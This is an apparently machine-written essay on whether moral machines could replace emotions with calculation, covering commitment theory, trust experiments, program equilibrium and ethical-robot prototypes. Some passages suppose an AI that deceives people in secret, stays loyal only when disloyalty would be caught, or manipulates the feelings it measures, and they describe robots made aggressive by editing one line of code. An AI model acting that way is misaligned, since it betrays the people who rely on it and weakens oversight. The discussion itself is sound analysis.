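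The judge's feelings are different. Suppose x gives a betrayal −10 on an ordinary day and −12 when she has a headache. A machine meant to predict what x will say should take account of the headache, but one meant to help her decide should not, since her headache makes no difference to Tom. Donors in the experiment by Sabato and Kogut treated the same victims differently depending on their own mood, and few of them would defend that as a moral principle. Even a machine that only predicts x's judgments may not need a separate term for her feelings if they depend entirely on features of the case that the machine already has.

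Aliman and Kester also depart from step 1 by wanting a function that most people in a society would find acceptable. A utilitarian wants the one that produces the most welfare, even if most people find it unacceptable. By Aliman and Kester's standard, a machine that valued eight sick children at eight times one child might be making a mistake if most people felt otherwise.

### Emotion as data

A designer could therefore agree that feelings are a poor way to calculate and still need them as data. Mara substitutes guilt for the whole calculation when she relies on it to decide. If a machine uses Tom's distress to estimate how much he would lose, that estimate is only one term in a calculation the machine carries out. The proxy claim is about Mara's kind of use. Even if that claim is true, replacing guilt as a method would not remove the need for evidence about what people suffer and enjoy.

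Feelings can also mislead a machine that uses them as data. If people feel equally sorry for one sick child and for a group of eight, a machine that measured value by their sympathy would treat the group as no more important than the one child. It could instead multiply the sympathy for one child by eight. The designer has to decide which feelings to treat as information and which to correct, which requires some prior view of what matters, in this case that each child counts equally.

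Collecting the data is also difficult. Aliman and Kester imagine people watching films or virtual-reality scenes of possible futures and assigning a value to each, but admit this would be impractical on a large scale. People would also have to predict how they would feel about futures unlike anything they have lived through, where experience has done the least to train their feelings.

A machine that affects people's lives can change the feelings it measures. If a machine kept Tom from finding out that Mara had betrayed him, it would record no distress, whether or not he had lost something he cared about. If it gradually persuaded him that secrets don't matter, it could then reveal them and still record no distress. A designer could guard against this by giving weight to what Tom wanted before the machine influenced him, but would then need a way to tell when he had changed his mind for good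 reasons of his own.

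## Game theory and trust experiments: emotions as commitments to others

The examples so far have assumed that Tom confides in Mara, but he does so partly because of what he expects her to do with the secret. If he expected her to judge case by case whether telling his sister would do more good than harm, he might keep it to himself. The way someone makes moral decisions can therefore affect welfare before they have a decision to make, because it changes how other people treat them.

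### Anger and the stolen briefcase

The economist Robert Frank built a theory of emotion on this idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). People often need to convince others that they will do something they will later have no reason to do. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* illustrates the problem with a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper would like to release his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to, but he doesn't believe her, because once she is free she will have no reason to keep the promise. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that each could give evidence against the other, but most victims have no such crime to confess.

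Frank proposes that emotions often solve such problems. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises his view that guilt restrains people when a dispassionate calculation favours cheating, and that anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more by punishing than they recover.

In one of Frank's examples, a man owns a $200 briefcase, and getting it back from a thief would cost him $300 in lost earnings. Someone who calculates case by case will let the theft go, because he would lose more by pursuing the thief. A thief who knows this can steal the briefcase safely. But if the owner is the kind of person who gets furious and goes to court whatever it costs, a thief who knows that will leave him alone, and he will keep his briefcase without losing any earnings.

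A utilitarian calculation leads to the same conclusion as a selfish one here, at least if it ignores later thefts. Going to court moves the briefcase from one person to another, costs $300 and makes the thief worse off. But if pursuing this thief would prevent, on average, more than half a theft in the future, it would save more than the extra $100 it costs, and someone who calculates would pursue him too. Frank's theory therefore adds most in cases that nobody else will hear about, where anger protects the owner only if the thief can recognise the owner's temperament beforehand.

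Game theorists usually dismiss a threat if carrying it out would not be in the threatener's interest. *Credible Threats* (2025) instead derives the credibility of threats from anger and frustration, which depend on the threatener's beliefs. If frustration comes from getting less than one expected, an owner who always expected to lose his briefcase would be less angry about losing it, and his threat would deter fewer thieves. The theory also makes it look less foolish to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, as the patients with ventromedial damage often did, provided that proposers know before making an offer that unfair ones are likely to be rejected.

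### Guilt and promises

Frank applies the same reasoning to two friends considering going into business together. If Ann put up the money and Ben ran the business, he could cheat her without getting caught. The figures below are invented, and they assume that Ben's guilt about cheating would cancel out $80 of his gain.

| What happens | Ann | Ben without guilt | Ben with guilt | Total money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
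| Ann does not invest | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ann invests and Ben is honest | +$50 | +$50 | +$50 | +$100 |
| Ann invests and Ben cheats | −$100 | +$110 | +$30 | +$10 |

Without guilt, Ben would cheat, since $110 is more than $50. Ann can foresee this, so she does not invest, and neither of them gains anything. If Ben would feel guilty enough about cheating to make honesty the better choice for him, Ann invests and both gain $50. Ben benefits from his capacity for guilt without having to feel guilty, because he does not cheat.

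Ann also has to know that Ben would feel guilty. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that a blush can embarrass someone by revealing a lie, but that a reputation for blushing is a great advantage where trust matters. The signal works only if it is hard to fake, and people have reason to fake it. Collins, in *Emotions*, quotes Richard Nixon on his "Madman Theory" that he could gain an advantage in Vietnam if the enemy believed he had lost his self-control.

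As the last column shows, a utilitarian Ben would compare totals of $100 and $10 and stay honest even if he felt no guilt. This limits the example, because Frank was mainly criticising people who calculate their own advantage, while the replacement claim concerns a machine that calculates everyone's advantage.

### When ignoring the calculation helps

The problem can arise for a utilitarian too. On the earlier figures, telling Tom's sister scores −2 in eight of Mara's ten dilemmas and +4 in the two safer ones. Suppose that all the harm from the quarrel and the lost trust falls on Tom. In the two safer cases, he then loses 5 + 3 = 8 units if Mara tells, and his sister gains 12. If Mara calculates perfectly, she will tell in those two cases, so Tom loses an average of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 units by confiding in her.

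Now suppose that having someone to talk to is worth 1 unit to Tom. If he knows that Mara calculates, he will not confide in her, and nobody gains anything. If he knows that guilt will keep her silent, he will confide in her and gain 1 unit. If Mara calculated without his knowing, the average total would be 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 units. Perfect calculation therefore gives the highest total when it is secret and the lowest when Tom knows about it. If talking were worth 2 units to Tom, he would confide in Mara either way, and calculating would again do better than guilt.

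This challenges the proxy claim, which implies that guilt would be better if it estimated the costs of telling more accurately. In this example, Tom benefits because Mara's guilt does not respond to the details of the case. If her guilt shrank whenever discovery became unlikely, it would match the calculation better, but she would lose Tom's trust. Similarly, Ann can trust Ben because his guilt adds a cost of $80 rather than measuring one that already existed.

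A weaker version of the proxy claim is still defensible. Guilt may be a good estimate of the value of being someone who keeps secrets, even if it is a bad estimate of the value of telling a particular secret. Hare defended trained feelings on similar grounds, though he was more concerned with people's errors and self-deception, whereas Frank's argument would apply even to someone who never made a mistake.

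### Whether utilitarians could keep promises

In 1967, before Frank's work, D. H. Hodgson argued that act utilitarianism could defeat itself in much the same way. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* quotes his claim that acting on the principle "would probably have worse consequences" than acting on more specific moral rules, even if nobody misapplied it.

Hodgson imagined a society in which everyone is a rational act utilitarian and everyone knows this. Suppose Ben promises to meet Ann at a café. Liberman (2020) explains that, on a simple act-consequentialist view, Ben ought to keep the promise only to the extent that fulfilling Ann's expectations leads to better results than disappointing them. So the promise gives Ben a reason to go only if Ann expects him there. But Ann, who knows how he thinks, will expect him only if he has a reason to go. Each depends on the other, so the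 promise seems to change nothing. The same argument applies to telling the truth, since a statement is useful only if the listener expects it to be true.

The philosophers David Lewis and Allan Gibbard replied that such an expectation can sustain itself once it exists, as when drivers keep to one side of the road because they expect others to. Suppose Ann and Ben could meet at the café or in the park. Meeting at either place is worth 10 units to each of them, and missing each other is worth nothing. If Ann goes to the café with probability q, going there is worth 10q to Ben and going to the park is worth 10(1 − q), so the café is better whenever q is above 0.5. If the promise makes Ann even slightly more likely to choose the café than the park, Ben should go there too. Ann can work this out, which makes her more confident about choosing the café.

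In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper objects that Lewis and Gibbard consider particular promises when the real question is whether there could be a general practice of promising. Promises and true statements presuppose a shared language, which depends on people's expectations about how others will use words. This objection is serious if utilitarians have to invent communication from nothing. But people already have languages and habits of honesty, and a machine that joined them could rely on both.

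The café is also an easy case, because Ann and Ben want the same thing. Suppose instead that Ann lends Ben $100 and he later realises that the money would do ten times as much good if he gave it to a malaria charity. If Ann were a utilitarian with the same information, she would agree that he should give it away. But an ordinary lender wants her money back, and she will not lend it to Ben if she knows he is a utilitarian. Hodgson also discussed a lone utilitarian in a society of non-utilitarians, whose position is closer to that of a moral machine, because the machine would have to make promises to people who do not share its principle.

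Cholbi (2013), in *A plethora of promises*, raises a different difficulty. On the most plausible utilitarian account, promises are valuable because they assure people that someone will do what was already desirable. If so, people seem to have a duty to make a promise whenever keeping it would produce the most welfare, which could mean making promises all day. That would exhaust Ben, but a machine could give thousands of assurances an hour, as long as people believed them.

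### Choosing a policy instead of an act

The main reply on behalf of machines is that they can compare policies as well as single acts. The briefcase's owner could calculate, before any theft, which policy towards thieves would leave him best off.

Calculating whether to pursue thieves does not require anger. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that someone will steal his briefcase if his policy is to let thieves go. That policy costs him an average of 0.3 × $200 = $60 a year. If a policy of pursuing every thief cuts the chance to 5%, it costs an average of 0.05 × $300 = $15. Pursuit is the better policy if it prevents more than a third of thefts. If thieves do not know about the policy, it prevents no thefts and costs 0.3 × $300 = $90.

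A machine could also choose policies more precise than an emotion. Many therapists tell new clients that they will keep everything confidential unless someone's life is in danger. Clients still confide in them because the exception is narrow and known in advance. Mara's guilt might keep her silent even in an emergency, or fail to keep her silent when it should. A machine could compare many possible exceptions and estimate how each would affect people's willingness to talk to it.

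The policy becomes hard to follow once someone has stolen the briefcase, because deterrence has already failed and pursuing the thief still costs $100 more than giving up. An agent that recalculates at this point will give up, and a thief who can predict this will not be deterred. The agent therefore has to follow the policy without reconsidering it. Designers could program a machine to do this, so it does not require emotion. Anger also provides some visible evidence that the person will follow through.

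### Programs that read each other

A machine might provide better evidence by letting others inspect its code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose two players can each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so in a single round two ordinary calculators will both defect and get 1 each.

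Both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The two programs then match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing her program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The programs bind the players to cooperate even if they feel no guilt and will never meet again.

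The simple version is fragile because it treats two programs as different if one contains an extra space. A more flexible program could simulate the other and copy its choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld suggested in 2019 that each should cooperate outright with a small probability and simulate the other the rest of the time. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average.

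In practice, the code that people inspect must also be the code that makes the decision. The owner must not be able to replace it after others have relied on it, which may require special hardware or an independent auditor. People must also be able to predict from the code what the machine will do. They could do this with a short rule about confidential information, but a large neural network consists of billions of learned numbers, and people who had them all might still be unable to predict whether the machine would keep a secret. As with the halting problem, no method can predict the behavior of every program, but people could insist on dealing only with programs simple enough to check.

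Commitment can also do harm, because a machine that can commit to keeping promises can also commit to carrying out threats. If two machines are dividing a sum of money and each has committed to rejecting any share below 60%, they will get nothing, just as two proud people might. Program equilibrium shows that commitment does not require emotion, but it does not show that machines will commit to the right things.

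### More computing power and less sincerity

Some people who discuss AI safety online worry that commitments like Mara's survive only because people are bad at calculating. Someone who constantly worked out whether to betray her friends would need to put a lot of effort into it, and her friends would often notice. For most people, actually caring about their friends is easier and benefits them more. Suppose exploiting her friends at every chance would gain her 5 units of benefit a year, but the effort and lost friendships would take away 8. Sincere care is then the better strategy. If more computing power reduced the loss to 2, exploitation would leave her 3 units ahead each year.

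This might not happen. Even a powerful agent would need some shortcuts, so simple rules and stable attachments might still be useful, and other agents may become better at detecting exploitation. But a very capable agent might decide in each situation how much calculation is worthwhile, and be loyal only when it could not get away with disloyalty.

The worry applies mainly to an agent that treats its friends' welfare as a means to its own goals. An agent that values their welfare for its own sake has no reason to exploit them, however easy calculation becomes. But more computing power does not by itself make an agent care about others. Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* connects this with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that making an artificial agent more intelligent would not necessarily make it more moral. Even a sincerely utilitarian machine might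 sometimes deceive people, since calculating in secret produced the best total in the example of Tom and Mara.

### Whom people trust

People cannot read each other's minds, and most cannot inspect a machine's code. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Molly Crockett says that people infer how trustworthy someone is by observing that person's judgments and decisions. Daniel Kahneman suggests that a consequentialist might worry them because such a person might decide, in some circumstances, to break a rule at their expense.

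Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested this with a trust game. Each participant received some money and could send any share of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplied the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Before playing, participants read their partner's judgment about a moral dilemma and the reason for it. One partner, for example, thought it better to save five lives than one, while another thought that killing people is just wrong.

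When 144 Americans each played with one partner for real money, they sent an average of 59% of their money to partners who opposed pushing the man off the footbridge and 40% to those who approved, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. Further studies used other dilemmas.

| Dilemma | Participants | Sent to a partner who opposed the killing | Sent to a partner who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, with real money | 144 | 59% | 40% |
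| Dropping the man through a trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Switch case | 122 | 53% | 59% |
| Wounded soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% |

The difference in the switch case was not statistically significant. In a larger study, 740 participants again sent more money, by 0.31 standard deviations, to the partner who opposed the killing in the footbridge case, but not in the switch case. When asked whom they would rather play with, 70% of those who read the footbridge case chose the partner who opposed the killing, while 64% of those who read the switch case chose the one who approved of it.

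So people seem to distrust someone who would use a person as a means, as in the footbridge and trapdoor cases, but they do not distrust every utilitarian verdict. In the soldier's case, an injured soldier is caught in a trap, the enemy will torture him to death, and he begs his commander not to leave him behind. Participants sent more money to the partner who thought the commander should kill him than to the one who said that killing is always wrong, which also counts against the idea that people simply prefer those who stick to rules.

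In a follow-up with 454 people, the soldier explicitly asked either to die or to live. Participants trusted partners more when their verdict respected his wishes. Among partners whose verdict did, trust was about equal whether the reason was utilitarian, a rule against killing, or respect for what he wanted. This suggests that people may not mind a machine calculating its verdict if the verdict respects their wishes. The psychologist David Pizarro, quoted by Newswise, says people want loyalty and respect from a partner "even when the mathematics of doing so don't necessarily work out".

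The entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one successful replication, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. The preference has exceptions, as the title of *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) indicates. In the footbridge studies, utilitarian participants generally sent about the same amount to each partner. Everett and colleagues stress that they measured how trustworthy people seem, and that people who refuse to push the man may be no more honest than anyone else. Frank's theory requires the signal to be roughly accurate, because otherwise cheats could profit by claiming to have principles.

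The other part of utilitarianism, equal concern for everyone, has different effects on trust. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, 2018) reports four studies in which 2,086 participants thought that someone with this attitude would make a worse friend but a better political leader. In a later study of about 23,000 people in 22 countries, leaders gained trust if they supported sending medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good, but lost trust if they supported harming some people for the greater good. Impartiality might therefore help a moral machine that advises a government, even though it would make Tom reluctant to confide in the machine.

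### Trust in artificial advisers

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, directly studied how people react to machines, in four experiments with 2,604 people in Britain. In the first, 1,008 participants read advice on dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the people hiding with it. The advice was the same for everyone, but some participants believed it came from human experts and others believed it came from artificial advisers. Participants trusted the artificial advisers less, were less willing to rely on them in future, and were more inclined to blame someone who followed their advice. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser were less confident that they would agree with it next time than those who agreed with a human one.

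Participants also trusted utilitarian advisers less than other advisers when harm was a means to saving people, whether the adviser was human or artificial. A second experiment, with 1,030 people, included dilemmas about helping strangers instead of family or neighbours. Participants again trusted the utilitarian advisers less, but in the dilemmas about helping, the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice. The difference remained in the dilemmas about harm, where it was larger for human advisers than for artificial ones. One possible reason is that participants expected machines to be utilitarian and were more surprised when they were not.

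The last two experiments tested whether people want an adviser to respond to changes in the situation. In the final one, 377 participants read about an armed man who will blow up an office unless an employee kills a colleague. Four advisers gave verdicts on three versions of the story. One always approved of the killing and one never did. A third approved only when the number of people saved rose from five to about 1,000. The fourth approved only when the employee was a woman instead of a man.

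Participants placed the most trust in the adviser who never approved and the least in the fourth adviser. They trusted the adviser who responded to the numbers less than the one who never approved, even though they agreed with both about equally often. Nearly half (48.5%) picked the adviser who always approved as most likely to be a machine.

Participants rated imaginary advisers and didn't have to depend on them. People might come to trust a machine after years of good advice, as they trust a navigation system. But Frank's theory would predict the preference for an adviser who never approves of killing, because people can rely on such an adviser without knowing what is at stake. A machine that maximised expected utility would change its verdict whenever the numbers changed enough. This flexibility makes it a good calculator but could also make people reluctant to trust it.

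## Robots and programs built to calculate the right act

The advisers in those experiments were imaginary, but since the early 2000s a few researchers have built real machines that calculate which act is right. The results are the most direct evidence on step 4 of the argument, the claim that a machine could get closer to the right answer than emotions do.

### Jeremy, a program that added up pleasure

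The most literal of these machines was a program called Jeremy, after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built it. The Andersons' website, Machine Ethics, dates it to 2004, and an account of the program followed in 2005. For each act under consideration, Jeremy computed

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

with one product for each person affected. Intensity might run from −2 for great displeasure to +2 for great pleasure, and duration might be in days. The right act was the one with the highest total, so Jeremy calculated expected utility with pleasure as the only value.

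The father in Hare's example, who owes his children a picnic and his friend a tour of the colleges, could have used it. The figures here are invented.

| Person | Picnic | Tour |
|---|---|---|
| First child | 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 1 × 0.9 = −0.9 |
| Second child | 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 1 × 0.9 = −0.9 |
| Friend | −1 × 2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.9 = 3.6 |
| Total | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Jeremy would recommend the picnic. The 0.8 is the chance of dry weather, and if it fell to 0.6, the picnic would score only 1.4 and Jeremy would recommend the tour instead. The father can look up the chance of dry weather, but no forecast covers how long his friend's pleasure will last. If it lasted three days instead of two, the tour would score 3.6.

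Jeremy needed these numbers as input. The Andersons acknowledged that getting them was a serious challenge, but treated it as separate from computing the right act from them. Step 4 requires both tasks. If the father feels guilty about his children and exaggerates their disappointment, Jeremy's arithmetic will be correct but based on exaggerated figures.

The scale also affects the answer. If the worst possible intensity is −2, three people's mildly pleasant days (+3 in total) outweigh one person's day of agony. A wider scale would prevent this, but someone has to decide how much wider.

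### Why its designers expected it to do better than people

The Andersons thought a machine might follow act utilitarianism better than people do. People tend to estimate instead of doing the arithmetic, and so make mistakes. They also favour themselves and those close to them, and overlook some possible acts. For decisions that affect very many people, such as a president's, the calculation may also take a person too long.

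The last reason is the strongest, since nobody disputes that computers are fast. The others depend on how accurate the input is. In the example of Mara's confidences, a machine that misclassified a third of her dilemmas did no better than her guilt, even though its arithmetic was correct. Equal weighting cannot remove a bias already in the numbers. Considering more acts helps only if the machine can estimate their value well, because the more options it compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one it picks, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

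The Andersons cautioned that the machine would need the same data as a person. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes the bolder claim that a machine's computation of utility is more reliable than human moral arithmetic could ever be. This is plausible for the addition alone, but it does not follow that the machine's verdicts are more reliable.

Jeremy's designers later moved away from act utilitarianism because they accepted the objections that it can sacrifice one person's rights for a greater total good and that it ignores what people deserve for their past conduct. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, any of which a stronger duty can override. One of their later programs, MedEthEx (2006), addressed whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's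 mind. The program scored each option on how far it satisfied or violated three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. It learned how to balance these duties from cases where experts in medical ethics agreed on the answer.

MedEthEx therefore calculates a summary of expert judgment. If the experts' judgments rest partly on sympathy for patients, some of the program's answers indirectly depend on that sympathy too. This makes it a poor test of whether calculation can replace feeling, although it may still be a useful adviser.

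### A robot that simulates before it acts

Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, recalls that he used to think a moral robot was impossible. He changed his mind after thinking about someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A passer-by who intervenes is a good person, but also has to predict what will happen if they don't. Roboticists could already make such predictions with the simulators they used to test their programs.

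Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, connected a small wheeled robot to a simulator they called a "consequence engine". Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible next actions for 10 seconds each, starting from the current positions of everyone in the arena. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, just fast enough to fit these 300 simulated seconds into each half second. The robot considered only its next action, so it avoided the exponential growth that makes long plans intractable.

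The engine then scored how dangerous each action would be for the robot and for the person, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that could stop someone from falling into a hole by blocking their path.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
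| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot took an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it took the action least dangerous for the person, which in this case was to move ahead and to the right. Winfield and colleagues note that this resembles the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction.

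The robot did not add its own danger score to the person's. It would attempt a rescue that was certain to destroy it (10) but reduced the danger to the person from 10 to 4, even though this would raise the total danger from 10 to 14. A utilitarian could agree, on the grounds that a robot has no welfare to lose. In that case, the rule gives the utilitarian answer when only one person is in danger and the simulator's prediction is certain to come true. The engine, however, attached no probabilities to its predictions.

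Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* (2015) describes the robot's ethics as consequentialist. The reason is partly practical, since a simulator can estimate consequences, but it is much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue.

### One robot in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the robot in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a square "hole" that existed only in software. Other robots, standing in for people, drove straight ahead, swerved to avoid obstacles and could not detect the hole. The rescuer had 30 actions to compare, so the researchers replaced the hand-written scores with a formula that favoured moving towards its destination and, more strongly, towards any robot in danger.

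On its own, the rescuer always avoided the hole. When one other robot headed for the hole, the rescuer left its route, came close enough to make the other robot swerve, and then continued to its destination. It succeeded in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not say how many there were.

In the last trial, two robots headed for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved both robots in 3, only one in 16, and neither in 14. A press account by Create Digital also reports 14 failures and attributes them to "dithering", or switching between goals too often to make much progress on either.

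According to the paper, the engine rated the two robots as equally urgent, so the rescuer tried to save both at once and reached neither. Its successes depended on chance, because the robots never started at exactly the same place and time. The engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first, and the rescuer set off towards that one. If it had time, it then saved the other too. Winfield adds that the rescuer could change its decision every half second, and that in one failed run it could easily have reached one of the two.

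The rescuer saved 22 of the 66 endangered robots (16 + 2 × 3). Picking one at random each time and sticking to that choice would probably have worked better than calculating, since it would have saved at least 33 if the rescuer could always have reached the robot it picked. That is plausible because the rescuer always succeeded when only one robot was in danger, although the starting positions were different.

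Yet the engine had correctly calculated that neither rescue was better than the other. The loss came from repeating the calculation after the robot had started to act. Like the owner of the stolen briefcase, the robot needed to stick to its choice. People who have set off towards one child may find it hard to turn back, and the same reluctance would have helped the robot.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing which of the two to save, because they thought it should have an ethical basis and not an engineering one. This is a good reason not to let an engineer decide whether a robot should save a child before an adult. It is a weaker reason against having the robot finish the rescue it has begun when the two rescues are equally urgent, since utilitarians and their opponents would both rather save one than neither.

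### What happened to the ethical robot

*An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes a later version that used humanoid robots. In four experiments, a robot with an added "Ethical Layer" prevented harm to a second robot that stood in for a person. The layer again predicted the outcomes of possible actions, then checked them against rules based on Asimov's laws.

Vanderelst and Winfield then showed how easily someone could misuse such a design. They programmed a robot to watch a person choose between two buttons and, if she moved towards the wrong one, to wave its arms and point to the correct one. They made the robot competitive by changing a single line of code, and aggressive by changing the same line in a different way.

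Winfield had believed that the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but this result changed his mind. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he describes his serious doubts about putting ethical decision making into driverless cars and other robots on which people's safety depends. He feared that unscrupulous people would tamper with the robots' ethics. In 2025 he wrote that ethical robots were still basic research and that none were in use in the real world.

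Keeping a machine's values separate from its calculations makes it more attractive as a replacement for emotions, but also exposes it to tampering. A designer can inspect the line that specifies whose safety the robot should protect and correct it if it is wrong, but a criminal can find the same line. Nobody can remove Mara's loyalty to Tom so quickly. Pressure and propaganda do change people's sympathies, but usually more slowly and one person at a time, whereas someone who altered the software for a fleet of cars could change every car at once.

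### A robot with a guilt variable

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed software for armed military robots in the late 2000s that includes a number modelled on guilt. The robot estimates how much unintended harm a strike will cause and afterwards compares the estimate with what happened. If the harm was worse than expected, the number rises. When the number passes certain thresholds, the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons, and at the maximum it can no longer use any. The number does not fall during a mission. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) cite Arkin's work as an example of machine ethics tested in simulation.

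Arkin's variable responds to harm that has already occurred, whereas Mara's guilt warns her before she acts. The variable does not help the robot predict the effects of the next strike, but acts more like a check on the robot's calculations. If the robot expected to harm nobody and then injured three bystanders, its sensors or its model of the situation may be faulty, and its next estimate may be wrong too.

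A machine could also reach this conclusion by calculating. Suppose one robot in ten has a hidden fault, that faulty robots cause unexpected harm in half of their strikes, and that sound robots do so in 5%. After one strike with unexpected harm, the probability that the robot is faulty is

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095, or about 53%.

After a second such strike in a row, it is about 92%. A guilt variable that disarmed the robot after two strikes in a row would give much the same result without any probabilities. In this sense, the proxy claim may be true of a machine, because its guilt would be a shortcut for estimating how far anyone should trust the robot.

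With this shortcut, the robot would also make the same kind of mistake as the lorry driver who feels guilty about an accident he could not have prevented. It would lose its weapons even if the harm resulted from bad luck. A robot that calculated could regain confidence after many harmless strikes, whereas Arkin's variable can only rise until the mission ends. This rigidity may be worth having, because a robot that decided for itself when to restore its weapons would rely on its record of the later strikes, and a fault in its sensors could also distort that record.

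### Whether reasoning is enough

In *Moral Machines* (2009), the philosopher Wendell Wallach and the cognitive scientist Colin Allen gave the best-known argument that moral machines may need more than reasoning. They suggest that a machine might need emotions, social skills, a body and an understanding of other minds to apply any moral theory well. For example, a machine may have a rule against humiliating people but fail to recognise that someone in front of it is humiliated.

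Allen explains in *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010) that they asked how to morally improve the machines engineers were already building, and tried not to prejudge what morality is or who can have it. They rated machines on how much they can do without supervision and on how sensitive they are to moral considerations. Jeremy would score low on the first scale because it only gave advice, and not very high on the second because it was sensitive only to what its user entered.

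The Andersons thought that a machine might learn to take suffering into account without having emotions. They accepted that acting morally requires sensitivity to suffering, and that people need empathy for this, but they thought emotions often stop people from doing what is right because people get carried away. They also rejected the argument from Damasio's patients. Evolution may have made human decisions depend on emotion, they argued, but engineers can design a machine to learn from its errors, discard unpromising options early and decide in limited time.

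Winfield's robot supports the Andersons on one point, because it took account of danger to others without anything resembling sympathy. However, discarding options early is what somatic markers are supposed to do, so some of the mechanisms the Andersons wanted would count as simple emotions on a functional definition of emotion. Much of the disagreement is about whether to call them that. The rest is about whether a machine can detect suffering well enough, which neither side could settle with the machines of the time.

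### Recent proposals for artificial emotion

The same disagreement continues in newer research. In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) review attempts to build emotion-like states into a machine's decisions, rather than have it recognise or display emotions. They do not mean that the machine feels anything. In one example, a humanoid robot with a battery sensor moved more cautiously as its power ran down, although nobody had programmed it to be anxious.

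Other systems use emotion to decide what to remember. One type of network stores events by their emotional character as well as their content. In one test of recognising people's emotions, it was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% for a version without the emotional part. In a second test, the figures were 89.3% and 80.0%. This suggests that emotional signals can be useful in a machine, but recognising an emotion is very different from deciding what to do about it.

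Critics argue that the signals could give a machine human faults, such as putting relief from its own negative state ahead of the task or becoming less objective. Li and colleagues also report that a robot assistant that apologised and showed emotion seemed more personable but took significantly longer to finish the job. That experiment tested displays of emotion, so it is weak evidence against internal signals like Arkin's.

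The critics also cite AlphaGo, which they say plays Go extremely well without emotion. On the other side, Li and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who identifies machine emotions with built-in cost functions and with a trained component that predicts how things will turn out. AlphaGo has a trained component that estimates how promising a position is. By LeCun's definition, it seems to have at least a simple form of emotion, so it is not evidence that machines can do well without any.

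Li and colleagues think emotion is unnecessary for narrow tasks but may be indispensable for highly autonomous machines. They propose mild, limited states, such as one like empathy that suppresses harmful behaviour and one like frustration that makes the machine change strategy after repeated failure. A separate control would switch off any state that exceeded safe limits. This would avoid some human faults, such as rage that a person cannot switch off. However, someone would have to set the limits. Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim conflicted with his principles, and a control that enforced those principles would have switched it off.

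They acknowledge that nobody has built such a control. They give a rating of "early" to emotion-like signals that are based on what is at stake for the machine, meaning that single laboratories have made prototypes that others have not replicated. Researchers also have no agreed measures for comparing emotional components across tasks. These are all deliberate designs, and emotion-like signals that arise from a machine's training raise different issues.

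### How well researchers have tested these machines

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 49 papers describing 48 machines designed to take account of ethics. More than half of the papers contained no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. About half of the rest used tests, and the others used formal proofs. A proof can show that a program does what its designers specified, but the specification may still be wrong.

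Most of the machines did not calculate expected utility. Tolmeijer and colleagues class nine as purely consequentialist, fifteen as based on duties or rules, and many of the others as combining theories. They list only two of the nine consequentialist machines as tested, both from Winfield's research. They list Jeremy as untested.

About three in four machines needed someone to prepare the input by hand. This matters for step 4 because much of the skill in a moral decision lies in noticing who is affected and how. If a person does this before the program starts, the test measures only the rest of the skill.

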